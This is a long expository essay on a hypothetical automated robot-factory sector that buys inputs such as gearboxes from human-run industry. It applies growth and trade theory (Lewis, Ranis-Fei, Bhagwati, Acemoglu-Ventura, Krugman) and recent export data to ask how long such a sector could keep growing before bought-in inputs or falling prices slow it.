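# An automated industrial enclave that trades with the human-run economy

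## What an automated industrial enclave is

An automated industrial enclave is a hypothetical part of the economy where robots and AI systems do the work of production. It cannot yet make everything it needs, so it buys the rest from ordinary industry. The simplest case is a factory where robots assemble other robots. The owners sell some of the new robots and keep the rest to build a second factory, and later a third. The robots weld their own frames, wind their own motors and pour the factories' foundations. The owners use the money from robot sales to buy joint gearboxes, control chips and machine tools (the lathes, mills and grinders that cut metal parts to shape) from companies with human workers.

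At first, the factories' orders are too small to strain suppliers. But if every factory builds another, and the new ones do the same, orders keep doubling while the gearbox maker expands at the pace of an ordinary business. A group of factories that buys one percent of the world's gearboxes would need more than all of today's output after seven doublings. By then, either the gearbox industry must have grown enormously, the robots must have started making gearboxes, or the growth must have slowed. How long could such a sector grow fast on inputs it buys before it had to make them itself?

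The answer affects who would hold power in the meantime. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) warn that if robot industry expands fast enough, the country leading in AI and robotics could soon gain a decisive economic and military advantage. As long as that industry buys its gearboxes and chips from others, the sellers have some power over it.

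### The boundary and what crosses it

An automated industrial enclave is like a separate country that trades with the conventional economy, which consists of human-run industry and households. A bought-in input is a good that the enclave needs but cannot yet make, so it buys it from the conventional economy. A plant belongs to the enclave if machines run it, regardless of where it is or who owns it. One company may own an unstaffed motor plant inside the enclave and a gearbox factory with three hundred machinists outside it.

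Human labour is then an import like any other. A technician who comes in to replace a worn elbow motor crosses the border just as the new motor does. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about how much of this labour a nearly automatic economy would require. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, raised the possibility of an AI population that needs only some thousands of people, who would wear head cameras and take directions from AI systems through earpieces. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, thought tens of millions more likely. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, he said, somebody has to be at that mine to do the one percent of the job that the robot can't. The two figures differ by a factor of about 10,000, and neither is based on a count.

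Besides labour, the enclave buys components (gearboxes, bearings, chips, sensors), machines (machine tools, transformers, turbines), electricity, and materials from steel to rare earths. It sells robots and other goods its factories make, and it hires out robot labour. Outside investors also provide money, which lets the enclave buy more than it sells for a time.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, comes closest to a formal description. Binder imagines an autonomous sector that "receives goods and services from the outside", adds them to its stock of machines and reinvests everything it makes. Investors divert part of national output to the sector every year and the sector sells nothing back, so the model has no prices for trade between the two. An enclave that had to earn the money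 for its inputs would be in a harder position.

### Five measures

Doubling time is how long output, or the stock of machines, takes to double at its current rate of growth. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. At that pace it would roughly triple in a decade, while doubling every year would increase it about a thousandfold over the same period.

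The other four are easier to follow with invented figures for the robot factory. Let each robot contain twenty bought gearboxes. Import content, the amount of bought-in input per unit of output, is then twenty gearboxes per robot, and as long as the design stays the same, purchases double whenever production does. Now let a robot sell for $30,000 and a gearbox cost $500. The terms of trade, the price of what the enclave sells divided by the price of what it buys, are 60: one robot pays for sixty gearboxes. If gearboxes are the only thing the factory buys, then

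share of robots it must sell = import content ÷ terms of trade = 20 ÷ 60 = 1/3.

The factory sells one robot in three and keeps two to build with. Suppose next that the robot's price falls to $15,000 because the factory has flooded its market, and that the gearbox's price rises to $750 because orders exceed what the makers can supply. The terms of trade drop to 20 gearboxes per robot. The factory must now sell every robot it makes just to buy gearboxes for the next batch, so it stops growing even though its machines all still work. Its import capacity, the volume of bought-in inputs that its sales revenue can pay for, has shrunk. Selling a thousand robots used to pay for sixty thousand gearboxes and now pays for twenty thousand.

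Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make, and the figure depends on what one counts. Suppose a factory makes all of a 60-kilogram robot except the gearboxes, which weigh 6 kilograms. Closure is 90 percent by mass. By value, at the original prices, it is only two-thirds, because the gearboxes account for $10,000 of the robot's $30,000. The factory cannot finish any robots without the gearboxes. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post by a manufacturing engineer on the forum LessWrong, calls such goods "vitamins", after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

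### Why automation would arrive in parts

An enclave can exist only if automation reaches some products well before others. Davidson and Hadshar give reasons to expect this, starting with the difference between desk work and manual work. Documents and screen recordings show how people do cognitive tasks, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Wholly virtual tasks also avoid real-world frictions. AI systems able to manage a factory would therefore come before robots able to staff one.

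In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers, monitoring them through phones or sensors and advising each one in real time. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then gradually take over, leaving people the tasks where replacing them gains the least, until robots outdo the best manual workers at everything. The early autonomous robots may specialise in making more robots, because that work would be so valuable. This specialisation would create an enclave. Without it, one would expect robots to be spread thinly across all of industry, with no distinct sector.

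The first stage also changes the trading partner. A human-run gearbox maker would have AI managers too, so its output could grow faster than it does today. It is hard to say how much that would help. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and a tenfold gain from better management and more workers is a large claim to base on studies of how much workers and firms differ today.

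They do not say which products would come first. According to the discussion under the LessWrong post, robots cope well with rigid parts that stack and bolt together, such as the stamped conductors in electric cars, but wiring harnesses still require people. One participant recalled that Tesla had great trouble getting robots to handle floppy sheets of cloth or insulation. Designers can eliminate some of these parts, for instance by foaming insulation in place, as refrigerator makers do. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* allows semiconductors to stay outside the automated core for a while.

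Lee attributes the difficulty of making chips to tacit knowledge that workers have but that isn't in textbooks. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, said another obstacle is that there is little reward for automating the production of many components far up the supply chain.

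Cotra replies that companies will train AI on tacit knowledge where it is worth money, and that general-purpose robots will learn the remaining tasks more or less together, much as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. If she is right, the period of partial automation will be short. She thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will be able to sustain and expand themselves without any human help within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 percent chance in the first twenty. He reasons largely from how slowly delivery robots and driverless taxis have spread since the technology began to work. That seems a fair guide to a business that must build, repair and finance physical machines, but a poor one if machines come to do the building and repairing.

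### Would such a sector outgrow the economy it buys from?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that futurists tend to expect an unrealistic degree of autarky, or self-sufficiency, in future technology. He traces modern wealth to specialisation, whose gains far exceed the cost of shipping goods, parts and materials around the world. Innovation also benefits from a larger economy. Each generation of smaller chips is harder to design than the last, and the industry copes because a richer world can spend more on the problem. Small, isolated regions grew more slowly.

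Hanson adds that one group could race ahead of everyone only if its progress depended solely on advances in its own field, and those advances were enough to overtake the world. He knew of no technology like that. He grants that self-sufficiency is physically possible but doubts that anyone would choose it, because although small isolated producers are becoming more capable, so are connected ones, which remain far ahead.

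In a later post, *Friendly Teams*, Hanson tested the idea on the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and email. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, having displaced almost nothing. Hanson thinks it failed because good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. This is weak evidence about factories, because it comes from one team that was short of money and whose tools still needed a person at the keyboard. Lee's example of chip plants supports the same point and is much closer to the enclave.

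Davidson and Hadshar expect the opposite outcome. They argue that once robots can do all physical work, factories will make the parts for the machines that make the parts, so growth will reinforce itself. Their estimate for the first doublings is about a year in the main text and a few years in the appendix. They note in a footnote to *The Industrial Explosion* that early growth can come from redirecting more and more of the world's existing factories towards robots, and that new factories are needed only when there are more robots than the existing ones could produce.

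Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees, and calculates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He assumes that the autonomous sector needs nothing from the non-automated economy, so his calculation in effect starts after the enclave phase has ended. He describes something much more like an enclave in the preceding years, when investors outbid everyone else for machinery, machine tools are scarce, and the prices of physical goods rise at first.

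These positions are less opposed than they look. Hanson is arguing against the self-contained group, not against fast growth itself, and the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists a 2001 paper of his among the estimates that agree with its own. An enclave that trades is not self-contained. On this reading, his argument implies a long trading phase, because buying from specialists stays cheaper than making everything at home. It gives much less reason to doubt that a sector with full access to the world's suppliers could grow faster than those suppliers, since the slow regions in his history were the ones without that access.

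How much the enclave would have to produce for itself, and how soon, is still disputed. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that nearly everything in an economy is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a self-sufficient sector would have to be at least as large as the economy of a big country. The author agreed that it would be very big but thought it would be far smaller than present-day manufacturing, most of which serves consumers, though neither of them gave a tally.

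Both sides of the argument about timing can accept that if automation covers 95 percent of tasks and every task is indispensable, output can rise at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 times before the remaining tasks hold it back. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such slowly improving tasks "weak links" and find that total output depends on them. Binder treats the factor of twenty as room to grow, because displaced workers can do the remaining tasks and engineers will probably have automated those too by the time production has grown twentyfold. This answer is reasonable where labour is the scarce input, but it applies poorly to gearboxes. Automation doesn't free up the machines that grind gears, which are busy with other customers' orders, so the enclave has to outbid those customers or wait for new machines.

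No enclave exists yet, and neither do the factories it would consist of, as Binder acknowledges. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots produced by 2025, and Cotra concedes that the current ones are not very useful. The evidence is therefore indirect. Theories of growth and trade set out the conditions under which bought-in inputs would run short or become too expensive, and simulations attach rates to them. Today's AI sector already buys chips and power equipment on a large scale, and its accounts show where the money comes from. Figures for world output give rough dates at which robot production would exhaust the supply of a part. Industry records show how long it takes to add capacity, and the shortages of transformers, gas turbines and memory chips between 2024 and 2026 show what buyers do while they wait. The war economies of the 1940s had to expand with too few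 machine tools, and several countries industrialised with imported machinery before they learned to build their own. Engineers have studied which parts a self-copying factory should make first, and economists have studied how much more people would buy if goods became cheap. Past embargoes provide evidence about what happens when sellers refuse to sell.

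## Growth theory on cheap inputs and when they end

The closest economists have to a theory of the enclave is a model of poor countries in which the cheap input bought from outside is labour. In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), W. Arthur Lewis asked how a small modern sector could keep growing inside a large, poor economy, and what would eventually slow it down.

### Lewis's model

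Lewis divides such an economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector is the mines, plantations and factories that use machinery and other capital. The subsistence sector is everyone else, including peasants, dock porters, petty traders and servants. It has more people than it has work for. If some members of a family leave a very small farm, the rest can bring in the same harvest by working harder.

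A factory owner in this economy only has to pay workers more than they would get by staying at home, even if that is less than they add to output. Lewis put the usual wage gap at 30 percent or more. The labor supply is "unlimited" only in the sense that more people want factory jobs at that wage than there are jobs.

The owner hires workers until one more would add no more to output than the wage. Those he hired earlier add more than they cost, and the difference is his profit. He spends part of it on machines, which make it worth hiring more people at the same wage. Profit rises with employment, and because wages don't rise, the gains from better technology also go to profit. If capital earns 20 percent a year and owners reinvest half of that, the sector grows by 10 percent a year, and nothing inside the sector lowers that rate.

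This ends when the spare workers run out. Employers must then compete for labour, so wages rise and reduce the profits that paid for the expansion. Economists call this moment the Lewis turning point.

A small example gives the timing. Let factories employ 1 million people, with another 7 million available at the going wage. Employment can grow eightfold, so

years to the turning point = ln(8) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate).

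The surplus lasts 22 years if employment grows at 10 percent a year, 11 years at 20 percent, and 3 years if employment doubles annually. A larger surplus gives a very fast-growing sector little extra time. Doubling the surplus to 14 million adds almost seven years at 10 percent growth, but less than one year if employment doubles annually.

Lewis also thought growth could stop before surplus labor ran out, and the cause he found most interesting was a rise in the price of food. If the capitalist sector grows no food, its expansion increases demand for food and raises its price relative to factory goods. Employers must then pay workers a larger share of their product to keep real wages the same. Governments could delay this by taxing away the farmers' gains, as Japan did from the 1880s and the Soviet Union did later, but an enclave cannot tax its suppliers. The problem would also disappear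 if capitalists ran plantations that fed their own workers, because they would no longer have to trade with the peasants for food. Similarly, an enclave that made its own gearboxes would not be exposed to a rise in suppliers' prices for them.

### Food can run short before workers do

Ranis and Fei (1961), in *A Theory of Economic Development*, thought Lewis had neglected agriculture. They divided the movement of workers from farms to industry into three phases.

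The people who leave in phase one were adding nothing to the harvest, so the food they ate at home is still available to feed them in the city. In phase two, every departure reduces the harvest, though by less than the person leaving used to eat. Food per industrial worker falls, food becomes more expensive, and wages rise when measured in industrial goods. By phase three, an additional farmhand produces more than the customary wage, so landlords start competing with the factories for workers, and farm wages rise as well.

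Ranis and Fei place Lewis's turning point at the start of phase two, when many people are still underemployed but food is already getting scarce. Investing in farming postpones the shortage, because higher yields leave more food for the cities. Higher yields also make each farmhand more valuable, so landlords start bidding for workers sooner, and with enough improvement phase two disappears. If investors put too much into factories and too little into farms, expensive food cuts industrial profits and makes farming the better investment, which pushes the economy back towards balance.

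They also calculated how fast industrial employment must grow to complete the transition. In a crowded Asian country with four-fifths of its people on farms and a population growing by 2.5 percent a year, it must grow by 10.2 percent a year to finish in five years, 5.0 percent to finish in twenty, and 3.7 percent to finish in fifty. The time to the turning point depends on how much faster industrial employment grows than the population, and if it grows no faster, the transition never ends.

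### Did the surplus exist?

The best-known test for surplus farm labour used the influenza of 1918–19, which killed millions of people in India. Theodore Schultz reasoned in *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964) that if labour had been in surplus, the survivors would have sown as much land as before. The sown area fell, and he concluded that there was no surplus.

Amartya Sen replied to Schultz in 1967 that an epidemic removes workers differently from a factory. A factory hires one son from a crowded holding and leaves his brothers to do the work. Influenza hit some households much harder than others, so land could lie idle with families that had lost too many people while their neighbours still had spare workers. The objection seems right to members of either camp who accept that land did not move freely between families, but it weakens Schultz's test without showing that a labour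 surplus existed.

Lewis's argument rests on a weaker assumption than the one Schultz tested. He wrote that it wasn't of fundamental importance whether an extra farmhand added nothing or very little, as long as more people wanted jobs at the going wage than employers would hire. The difference matters more for Ranis and Fei, because if Schultz was right, India had no phase one, and industrial growth would have made food more expensive from the start.

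Dating a turning point has proved just as hard. The economist Cai Fang put China's at around 2004, when coastal factories began to report shortages of migrant workers. In a 2013 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Das and N'Diaye expected it between 2020 and 2025, because they estimated that China still had a large reserve of underemployed people. Wages can rise in the cities while spare workers remain in the villages if something keeps those workers from moving. Gearbox prices would be a similarly unreliable sign that cheap supply had ended, since a price can also jump because one plant is down for repairs.

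### Gearboxes in place of workers

For the enclave, the surplus is its suppliers' idle plant, plus whatever other customers give up when the enclave outbids them. To illustrate how long that surplus lasts, suppose gearbox makers sell 100,000 units a year and could make 125,000 with their existing plant. The enclave buys 1,000 of the units sold in the first year and doubles its purchases every year, while everyone else's demand stays flat.

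The enclave reaches its turning point after 4.7 years, when the idle capacity runs out and the enclave can get more only by paying a higher price. If the price rises until other customers give up half their purchases, the enclave can keep doubling for another year and a half. If the makers also expand capacity by 5 percent a year from the beginning, and all of the increase goes to the enclave, the turning point moves to 6.1 years and the final limit to about 7.

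Using idle capacity resembles phase one, because it takes nothing from anybody. Outbidding other customers is more like phase two, because the buyers who value gearboxes least drop out first and each further batch costs more. Some of those buyers may also supply the enclave, and a machine-tool builder that can't get gearboxes will deliver fewer machine tools.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because a bearing maker can build another plant, while a country's labour force is more or less fixed in the short run. Lewis called skilled labour a "quasi-bottleneck" because employers or governments could train more welders and electricians after some delay. He considered capital and natural resources the real bottlenecks. Bearings and gearboxes are quasi-bottlenecks in the same sense. Their price may rise at the turning point, fall back when new plants open, and rise again once the enclave's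 demand catches up with the new capacity. The shortages of 2024–2026 provide some measurements of how large those swings can be. But a new gearbox plant needs grinding machines, which come from other makers with their own waiting lists, so gearbox production can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest input allows.

When wages rose at home, Lewis's capitalists could also bring in immigrants or invest in countries that still had labour to spare. The enclave can likewise order from gearbox makers in other countries, until it is buying from all of them.

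### How the price slows the faster sector

What happens after the turning point depends on the price between the two sectors. Take the robot factory again, with its twenty bought gearboxes per robot, and suppose that every robot builds one new robot a year and none wears out. The factory keeps whatever it doesn't have to sell to pay for gearboxes, so

growth rate = 1 − (20 ÷ terms of trade).

| Gearboxes that one robot pays for | Share of robots sold | Yearly growth of the robot stock |
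|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 80% | 20% |
| 21 | 95% | 5% |

Suppose the enclave already buys nearly all gearboxes, and gearbox output grows by 5 percent a year. At terms of trade of 60 gearboxes per robot, the enclave's demand for gearboxes would grow by 67 percent a year, far faster than supply. Gearboxes become more expensive relative to robots, so the enclave has to sell more of its robots and keeps fewer to build with. The shortage persists and the relative price of gearboxes keeps rising until one robot trades for only about 21 gearboxes, at which point the enclave grows no faster than gearbox output.

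*The Terms of Trade and Equilibrium Growth in the World Economy* (Findlay 1980) models this structure on a world scale. The South has Lewis's unlimited labour and buys its machines from an industrial North. The North has full employment, so its growth depends on its labour force and technical progress. The terms of trade adjust until the South grows at the same rate as the North. The enclave corresponds to the South in this model, despite its technology.

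*Land-constrained growth in a developing economy* (Gupta 2022) includes the same adjustment in its model of India. Farms buy their equipment from industry, so their growth rate is the share of output they save, times output per unit of capital, divided by the relative price of equipment. Industry makes its own equipment, so its growth rate is its profit share times its output per unit of capital, regardless of that price. If farms grow faster than industry, equipment becomes more expensive until they slow to industry's pace.

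In this model, industry buys food from the farms, but the food supply never limits industry because real wages fall until demand for food matches supply. That assumption wouldn't carry over to gearboxes, because a worker can eat somewhat less, but a robot that needs twenty gearboxes doesn't work with eighteen.

### When the supplier speeds up

The 5 percent in the example is an assumption, and a rising gearbox price gives the makers a reason to expand and the money to do it. Whether they do is the main uncertainty in the theory of Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist who spent much of his later career studying the balance between industry and primary production. In his 1984 Milan lectures, he called manufacturing the "engine of growth", and a few pages later he said that the amount of corn farmers sell determines industrial employment.

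Skott (1997), in *Growth and Stagnation in a Two-Sector Model*, put the lectures into equations to find out which claim was true. The answer depends on how farmers invest. If they spend everything they save on equipment from industry, a higher crop price lets them buy more of it, and their capital eventually grows as fast as industry's, at a rate set by industry. If they invest only where the return matches the going rate of interest, the common growth rate depends on conditions in both sectors.

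In the robot example, 95 of every 100 new robots leave the enclave. Supply will probably go on growing at 5 percent if they end up cleaning houses, but it won't if they end up in gearbox factories and can raise output there. Bhaduri and Skarstein (2003), in *Effective demand and the terms of trade in a dual economy*, also stress what suppliers do with their income. Farmers who earn more can buy more industrial goods, and in their model a change in the terms of trade has the opposite effect on long-term industrial growth from the one it has in Lewis's.

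In Skott's model, growth can continue even when farm capital has diminishing returns. If a 1 percent increase in farm capital yields only 0.8 percent more crops, industrial output per worker must rise by at least 0.2 percent for every 1 percent of growth in capital. Otherwise, food eventually becomes so expensive that industrial wages fall below the minimum that workers need.

Kaldor worried that unstable commodity prices would harm growth, and he wanted international buffer stocks to steady them. In a 1986 paper he argued that with stable prices, primary production could probably keep up with any feasible growth of industry. But *North-South Growth and the Terms of Trade*, a 1989 paper by Molana and Vines, finds that after a shock the terms of trade may overshoot or move in cycles, and may never settle. Prices that move this way are a poor guide for a gearbox maker deciding on a plant that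 will take years to build.

The enclave can also make do with less of the scarce input. Kaldor thought continued growth depended on innovations that get more out of the same land, and he pointed out that Europe's shortage of wood in the eighteenth century led people to make coke from coal. The robot factory could similarly design robots that need fewer bought gearboxes. If gearbox supply grows by 5 percent a year and engineers cut the number per robot by 20 percent a year, robot output can grow by 1.05 ÷ 0.80 − 1 = 31 percent a year. To double output every year with the same growth in supply, they would have to cut the number per robot by almost half each year, from twenty to ten or eleven after one year, five or six after two, and an average of less than one after five.

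## Trade theory on falling export prices and rising input prices

Even if gearboxes stay cheap, the robot factory's revenue from each robot can come to buy fewer of them. If the factory doubles its output every year while its customers' incomes grow by a few percent, it has to cut its price to sell the extra robots.

### What a doubling of sales earns

How far the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, quantity is proportional to price^(−e), so price is proportional to quantity^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, which gives

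revenue ∝ volume^(1 − 1/e),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". At e = 2, doubling the volume multiplies revenue by 1.41. At e = 1 the price halves and revenue stays the same. At e = 0.8 revenue is multiplied by 0.84, so the factory ships twice as many robots and earns 16 percent less.

This holds for a seller that supplies the whole market. Suppose the enclave sells only one of every hundred robots, its rivals keep selling the other ninety-nine, and e = 2. The enclave's first doubling of output raises world sales by only 1 percent and multiplies its revenue by 1.99. The seventh doubling takes its sales past those of its rivals and multiplies its revenue by 1.69. With further doublings, the multiple falls toward 1.41. An enclave with a small market share would therefore see little sign of the problem in its own accounts.

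### Immiserizing growth

In *Immiserizing Growth*, Bhagwati (1958) showed that a country can grow and end up poorer, and worked out when this happens. He modeled two countries trading two goods, with full employment in both and growth in only one, and found the fall in the terms of trade that would exactly cancel the growing country's gain. If the growing country still wants more imports at those terms than the other country will supply, the price of imports has to rise further, and growth makes the growing country worse off.

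In simplified notation, his condition is

(C ÷ M) × a + (Y ÷ M) × b + g < 1 − e.

M is the quantity of imports, Y is home production of the same good, and C is total home use. The terms a and b measure how strongly home users cut back and home producers expand, respectively, when the good's price rises. The extra home production that growth brings at unchanged prices is g, and e is the elasticity of foreign demand for the country's exports. Neither a nor b can be negative, so growth can impoverish the country only if foreign demand is inelastic (e below 1) or if growth shrinks home production of the imported good (g below 0).

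An early enclave is about as exposed to falling export prices and rising input prices as an economy can be. The robot factory makes no gearboxes, so Y and g are zero and C equals M. Its design needs twenty gearboxes whatever their price, so a is also zero. With these values, the condition simplifies to e < 1.

Bhagwati cites a result by the economist Harry Johnson that makes a negative g plausible. If one industry becomes more efficient while the other's technology, the country's resources and relative prices stay the same, the other industry's output must fall. Suppose the enclave has a small gearbox line and finds a better way to assemble robots. It then gains by moving machines from the gearbox line to assembly, which makes it more dependent on bought gearboxes just as it needs more of them.

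Bhagwati's condition concerns real income, which can rise even when the terms of trade and import capacity both fall. The terms of trade worsen whenever extra sales lower the price, however elastic demand is. If input prices are fixed, import capacity falls only when e is below 1. Real income also includes the output that the seller keeps. If a country makes none of the imported good and always spends a third of its income on it, a = 2/3, so growth makes the country poorer only if e is below 1/3. At e = 0.8, doubling its output would cut its imports by 16 percent but leave it about 50 percent better off, because it would keep twice as many of its own goods. The robot factory can't make up for lost imports this way, because it needs gearboxes to build robots and extra robots can't replace them.

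The price of robots also depends on whether the enclave has one owner or several. A single owner facing inelastic demand would sell fewer robots at a higher price, while competing owners would each gain by selling more, which would lower the price they all receive.

### When input prices rise too

Now let gearbox makers supply more only at a higher price. With a supply elasticity of s, the gearbox price is proportional to volume^(1/s), so the bill for gearboxes is proportional to volume^((s + 1)/s). If the factory spends all its revenue on gearboxes, the volume it can buy is proportional to revenue^(s/(s + 1)). Combined with the revenue formula, this gives

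import volume ∝ output^[(1 − 1/e) × s/(s + 1)].

At e = 2 and s = 1 the exponent is one-quarter, so doubling output multiplies import volume by only 1.19.

Suppose the factory in the running example makes 3,000 robots a year, sells 1,000 of them at $30,000 each, and buys 60,000 gearboxes at $500 each, or twenty for every robot it makes. After it doubles its output, it sells 2,000 robots at about $21,200 each, for revenue of $42.4 million. The gearbox price has risen to about $595, so the factory can buy roughly 71,000. The terms of trade have fallen from 60 gearboxes per robot sold to about 36. Because the factory now makes 6,000 robots, its engineers have to build each one with just under twelve bought gearboxes instead of twenty.

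More generally, import content has to fall at every doubling by the following amounts:

| Demand elasticity, e | Import volume after a doubling, input price fixed | Import volume after a doubling, s = 1 | Required cut in import content, input price fixed | Required cut in import content, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ×0.84 | ×0.92 | 58% | 54% |
| 1 | ×1.00 | ×1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | ×1.41 | ×1.19 | 29% | 41% |
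| 5 | ×1.74 | ×1.32 | 13% | 34% |
| Unlimited | ×2.00 | ×1.41 | 0% | 29% |

The bottom row shows a factory that can sell any number of robots at the same price. It must still cut import content per robot by 29 percent each time output doubles, because its own orders make gearboxes more expensive. In the top row, the rising supply curve helps a little, because the factory's revenue falls as output grows, so it orders fewer gearboxes and they get cheaper. If output doubles every year at e = 2 and s = 1, the factory must go from importing twenty gearboxes per robot to about one and a half after five years.

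These figures depend on several assumptions. The factory always sells the same share of its output, and it pays for imports entirely out of sales, without borrowing. It dominates both markets, and neither market grows by itself.

If the factory sold every robot instead of the fixed one in three, it could buy only 32 percent more gearboxes at e = 2 and s = 1, and it could make this change only once. Growth outside the enclave also helps little. If demand for robots and the supply of gearboxes each grew by 5 percent a year at unchanged prices, an enclave that doubled annually would have to cut import content by 38 percent a year, instead of 41 percent without that growth. The assumed market share matters much more, because a factory with 1 percent of both markets can double several times before either price moves far.

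Once it does dominate both markets, a factory that never changes its design eventually grows at

(s × growth of demand + e × growth of supply) ÷ (s + e).

With e = 2 and s = 1, the enclave's growth rate is two-thirds of the growth rate of gearbox supply plus one-third of the growth rate of robot demand. If both grow by 5 percent, so does the enclave, as in Findlay's model.

### How far export prices fall when countries grow

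The most useful estimate of e for whole economies comes from Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*. They tried to explain why income gaps between countries had stayed roughly stable since 1960 although some countries invest far more than others. In their model, each country makes its own set of products. A country that adds capital faster than average has to sell more of the same products, so their prices fall and new capital earns less, which slows the country's growth to the world rate. Its income rises with capital to the power (e − 1)/e, just as revenue rises with volume in the formula above. They assume that e is greater than 1, which excludes immiserizing growth.

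In Acemoglu and Ventura's data for 1965–1985, growth and the terms of trade show no relationship. This could be because countries grow for different reasons. Better technology can raise both a country's income and the price of its exports, which hides the effect of greater volume. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore isolated the growth that comes from catching up. A country that starts out poor relative to its schooling and life expectancy tends to accumulate capital quickly, and among 79 countries, each extra percentage point of catch-up growth was associated with a 0.6-point worsening in the terms of trade. That implies an e of about 2.6, at which doubling volume would cut the price by 23 percent and multiply revenue by 1.53.

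They rightly advise caution about the estimate. The standard error is almost half the size of the effect, and without the five oil exporters the result is not significant at the 5 percent level. The countries in the sample also exported many kinds of goods and grew at ordinary rates. An enclave that doubled every year and sold mainly robots could face a much lower e. It could also face a higher e while it is small, and estimates for single industries mostly lie between 2 and 10.

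### Selling new products instead

Krugman had already raised an objection to this mechanism in *Differences in Income Elasticities and Trends in Real Exchange Rates* (1988, published as a journal article in 1989), starting from the example of postwar Japan. Japan's economy grew by 9.4 percent a year between 1955 and 1965, compared with 3.5 percent in the United States and 2.8 percent in Britain. If anything, Japanese goods became more expensive relative to American ones, although by the usual reasoning they should have become steadily cheaper.

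Krugman revisited 1969 estimates of how trade responds to income. A 1 percent rise in foreign incomes raised purchases of Japanese exports by 3.55 percent, while a 1 percent rise in Japanese income raised Japan's imports by only 1.23 percent. Britain's figures were 0.86 and 1.66 percent. Across thirteen industrial countries, faster-growing economies had a higher ratio of the first figure to the second, by about enough to keep relative prices steady.

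He thought the causation ran from growth to the ratio. Fast-growing countries widen the range of goods they make, so "Japanese exports" covers more products each year and demand for the whole group appears to grow. In his model, every product has a fixed setup cost, and a firm does better by launching a new product than by competing in an existing market. A country with twice the resources makes twice as many products, each in the same quantity and at the same price.

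The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Krugman found a similar pattern for 1971–1986, but with a wide margin of error, and he admitted that it "needs a little squinting to see in the charts". A later International Monetary Fund working paper, *Growth, Expansion of Markets, and Income Elasticities in World Trade*, likewise finds that long-run shifts in exchange rates or trade balances are much smaller than conventional estimates predict.

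Acemoglu and Ventura agree that export prices would hold if a country's range of products grew in step with its income, but they doubt that it does. Launching a product takes workers, and wages rise as a country gets richer, so in their model the setup cost rises as fast as sales and the number of products stays constant. This argument may fail for an enclave, where AI would do the design work and robots much of the tooling. If launching a product gets cheaper as the enclave grows, Krugman's account fits better. But if every new product needs bought-in moulds and grinding machines, launch costs rise with the price of those inputs, and the problem Acemoglu and Ventura describe returns.

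Krugman's equations also imply a limit on how much new products can raise the enclave's export earnings. The enclave's share of outsiders' spending equals its share of the world's products. If it starts with half of the products, doubling its range raises its share of that spending from half to two-thirds, and doubling again raises it to four-fifths. Its exports therefore rise by 33 percent and then by only 20 percent, even though no price has fallen, because outsiders can't spend more than they earn. With balanced trade, imports rise no faster than exports, so as output doubles each time, imports per unit of output fall by a third and then by 40 percent.

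### Chinese exports in 2026

China's recent exports appear to support Krugman's argument. From January to October 2026, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026), the country exported 49.6 percent more cars than a year earlier and earned 52.2 percent more from them, so the average price rose slightly. Exports of integrated circuits more than doubled in value, to $341 billion. China Briefing's *China’s Exports in 2026* (2026) attributes the year's double-digit export growth to chips and AI hardware, the kind of shift in product mix that Krugman described.

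But prices and volumes also rise together when demand grows, whatever the seller does. In Hürriyet Daily News' *China heads for record trade surplus as exports surge* (2026), an economist at Capital Economics attributes higher electronics prices to the AI boom and a shortage of memory chips. Energy and commodity costs also rose because of conflict in the Middle East. Acemoglu and Ventura had the same difficulty with their uncorrected data, and one such year is not enough for a reliable estimate of e. The car figures do show that a large exporter can sell 50% more cars without cutting its average price, at least when some buyers may be moving to more expensive models.

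### Solar modules since 2022

Solar modules are a better test because manufacturers added capacity much faster than demand grew and the product changed less. Module prices fell by 50 percent in 2023 and another 25 percent in 2024, according to Power Peak Digest's *China solar PV export value and capacity trends from 2017 to 2025*, which summarises a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. That left prices at 37.5 percent of their earlier level, so manufacturers had to sell 2.7 times as much to keep revenue constant.

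Enerdata's *The new Global Reality for PV Module Manufacturers* (2026) puts shipments in 2025 at 643 gigawatts, down 6 percent after four years of rapid growth, even though installations reached a record. Factories could have made 1,315 gigawatts. At e = 1, selling all of that would have required prices to halve again, and manufacturers left much of the capacity idle instead. The revenue formula sets no lower limit on price, but the robot factory's input costs do. Each robot contains twenty gearboxes at $500 each, so the factory would lose money on every sale below $10,000 and would stop expanding before its price got that low.

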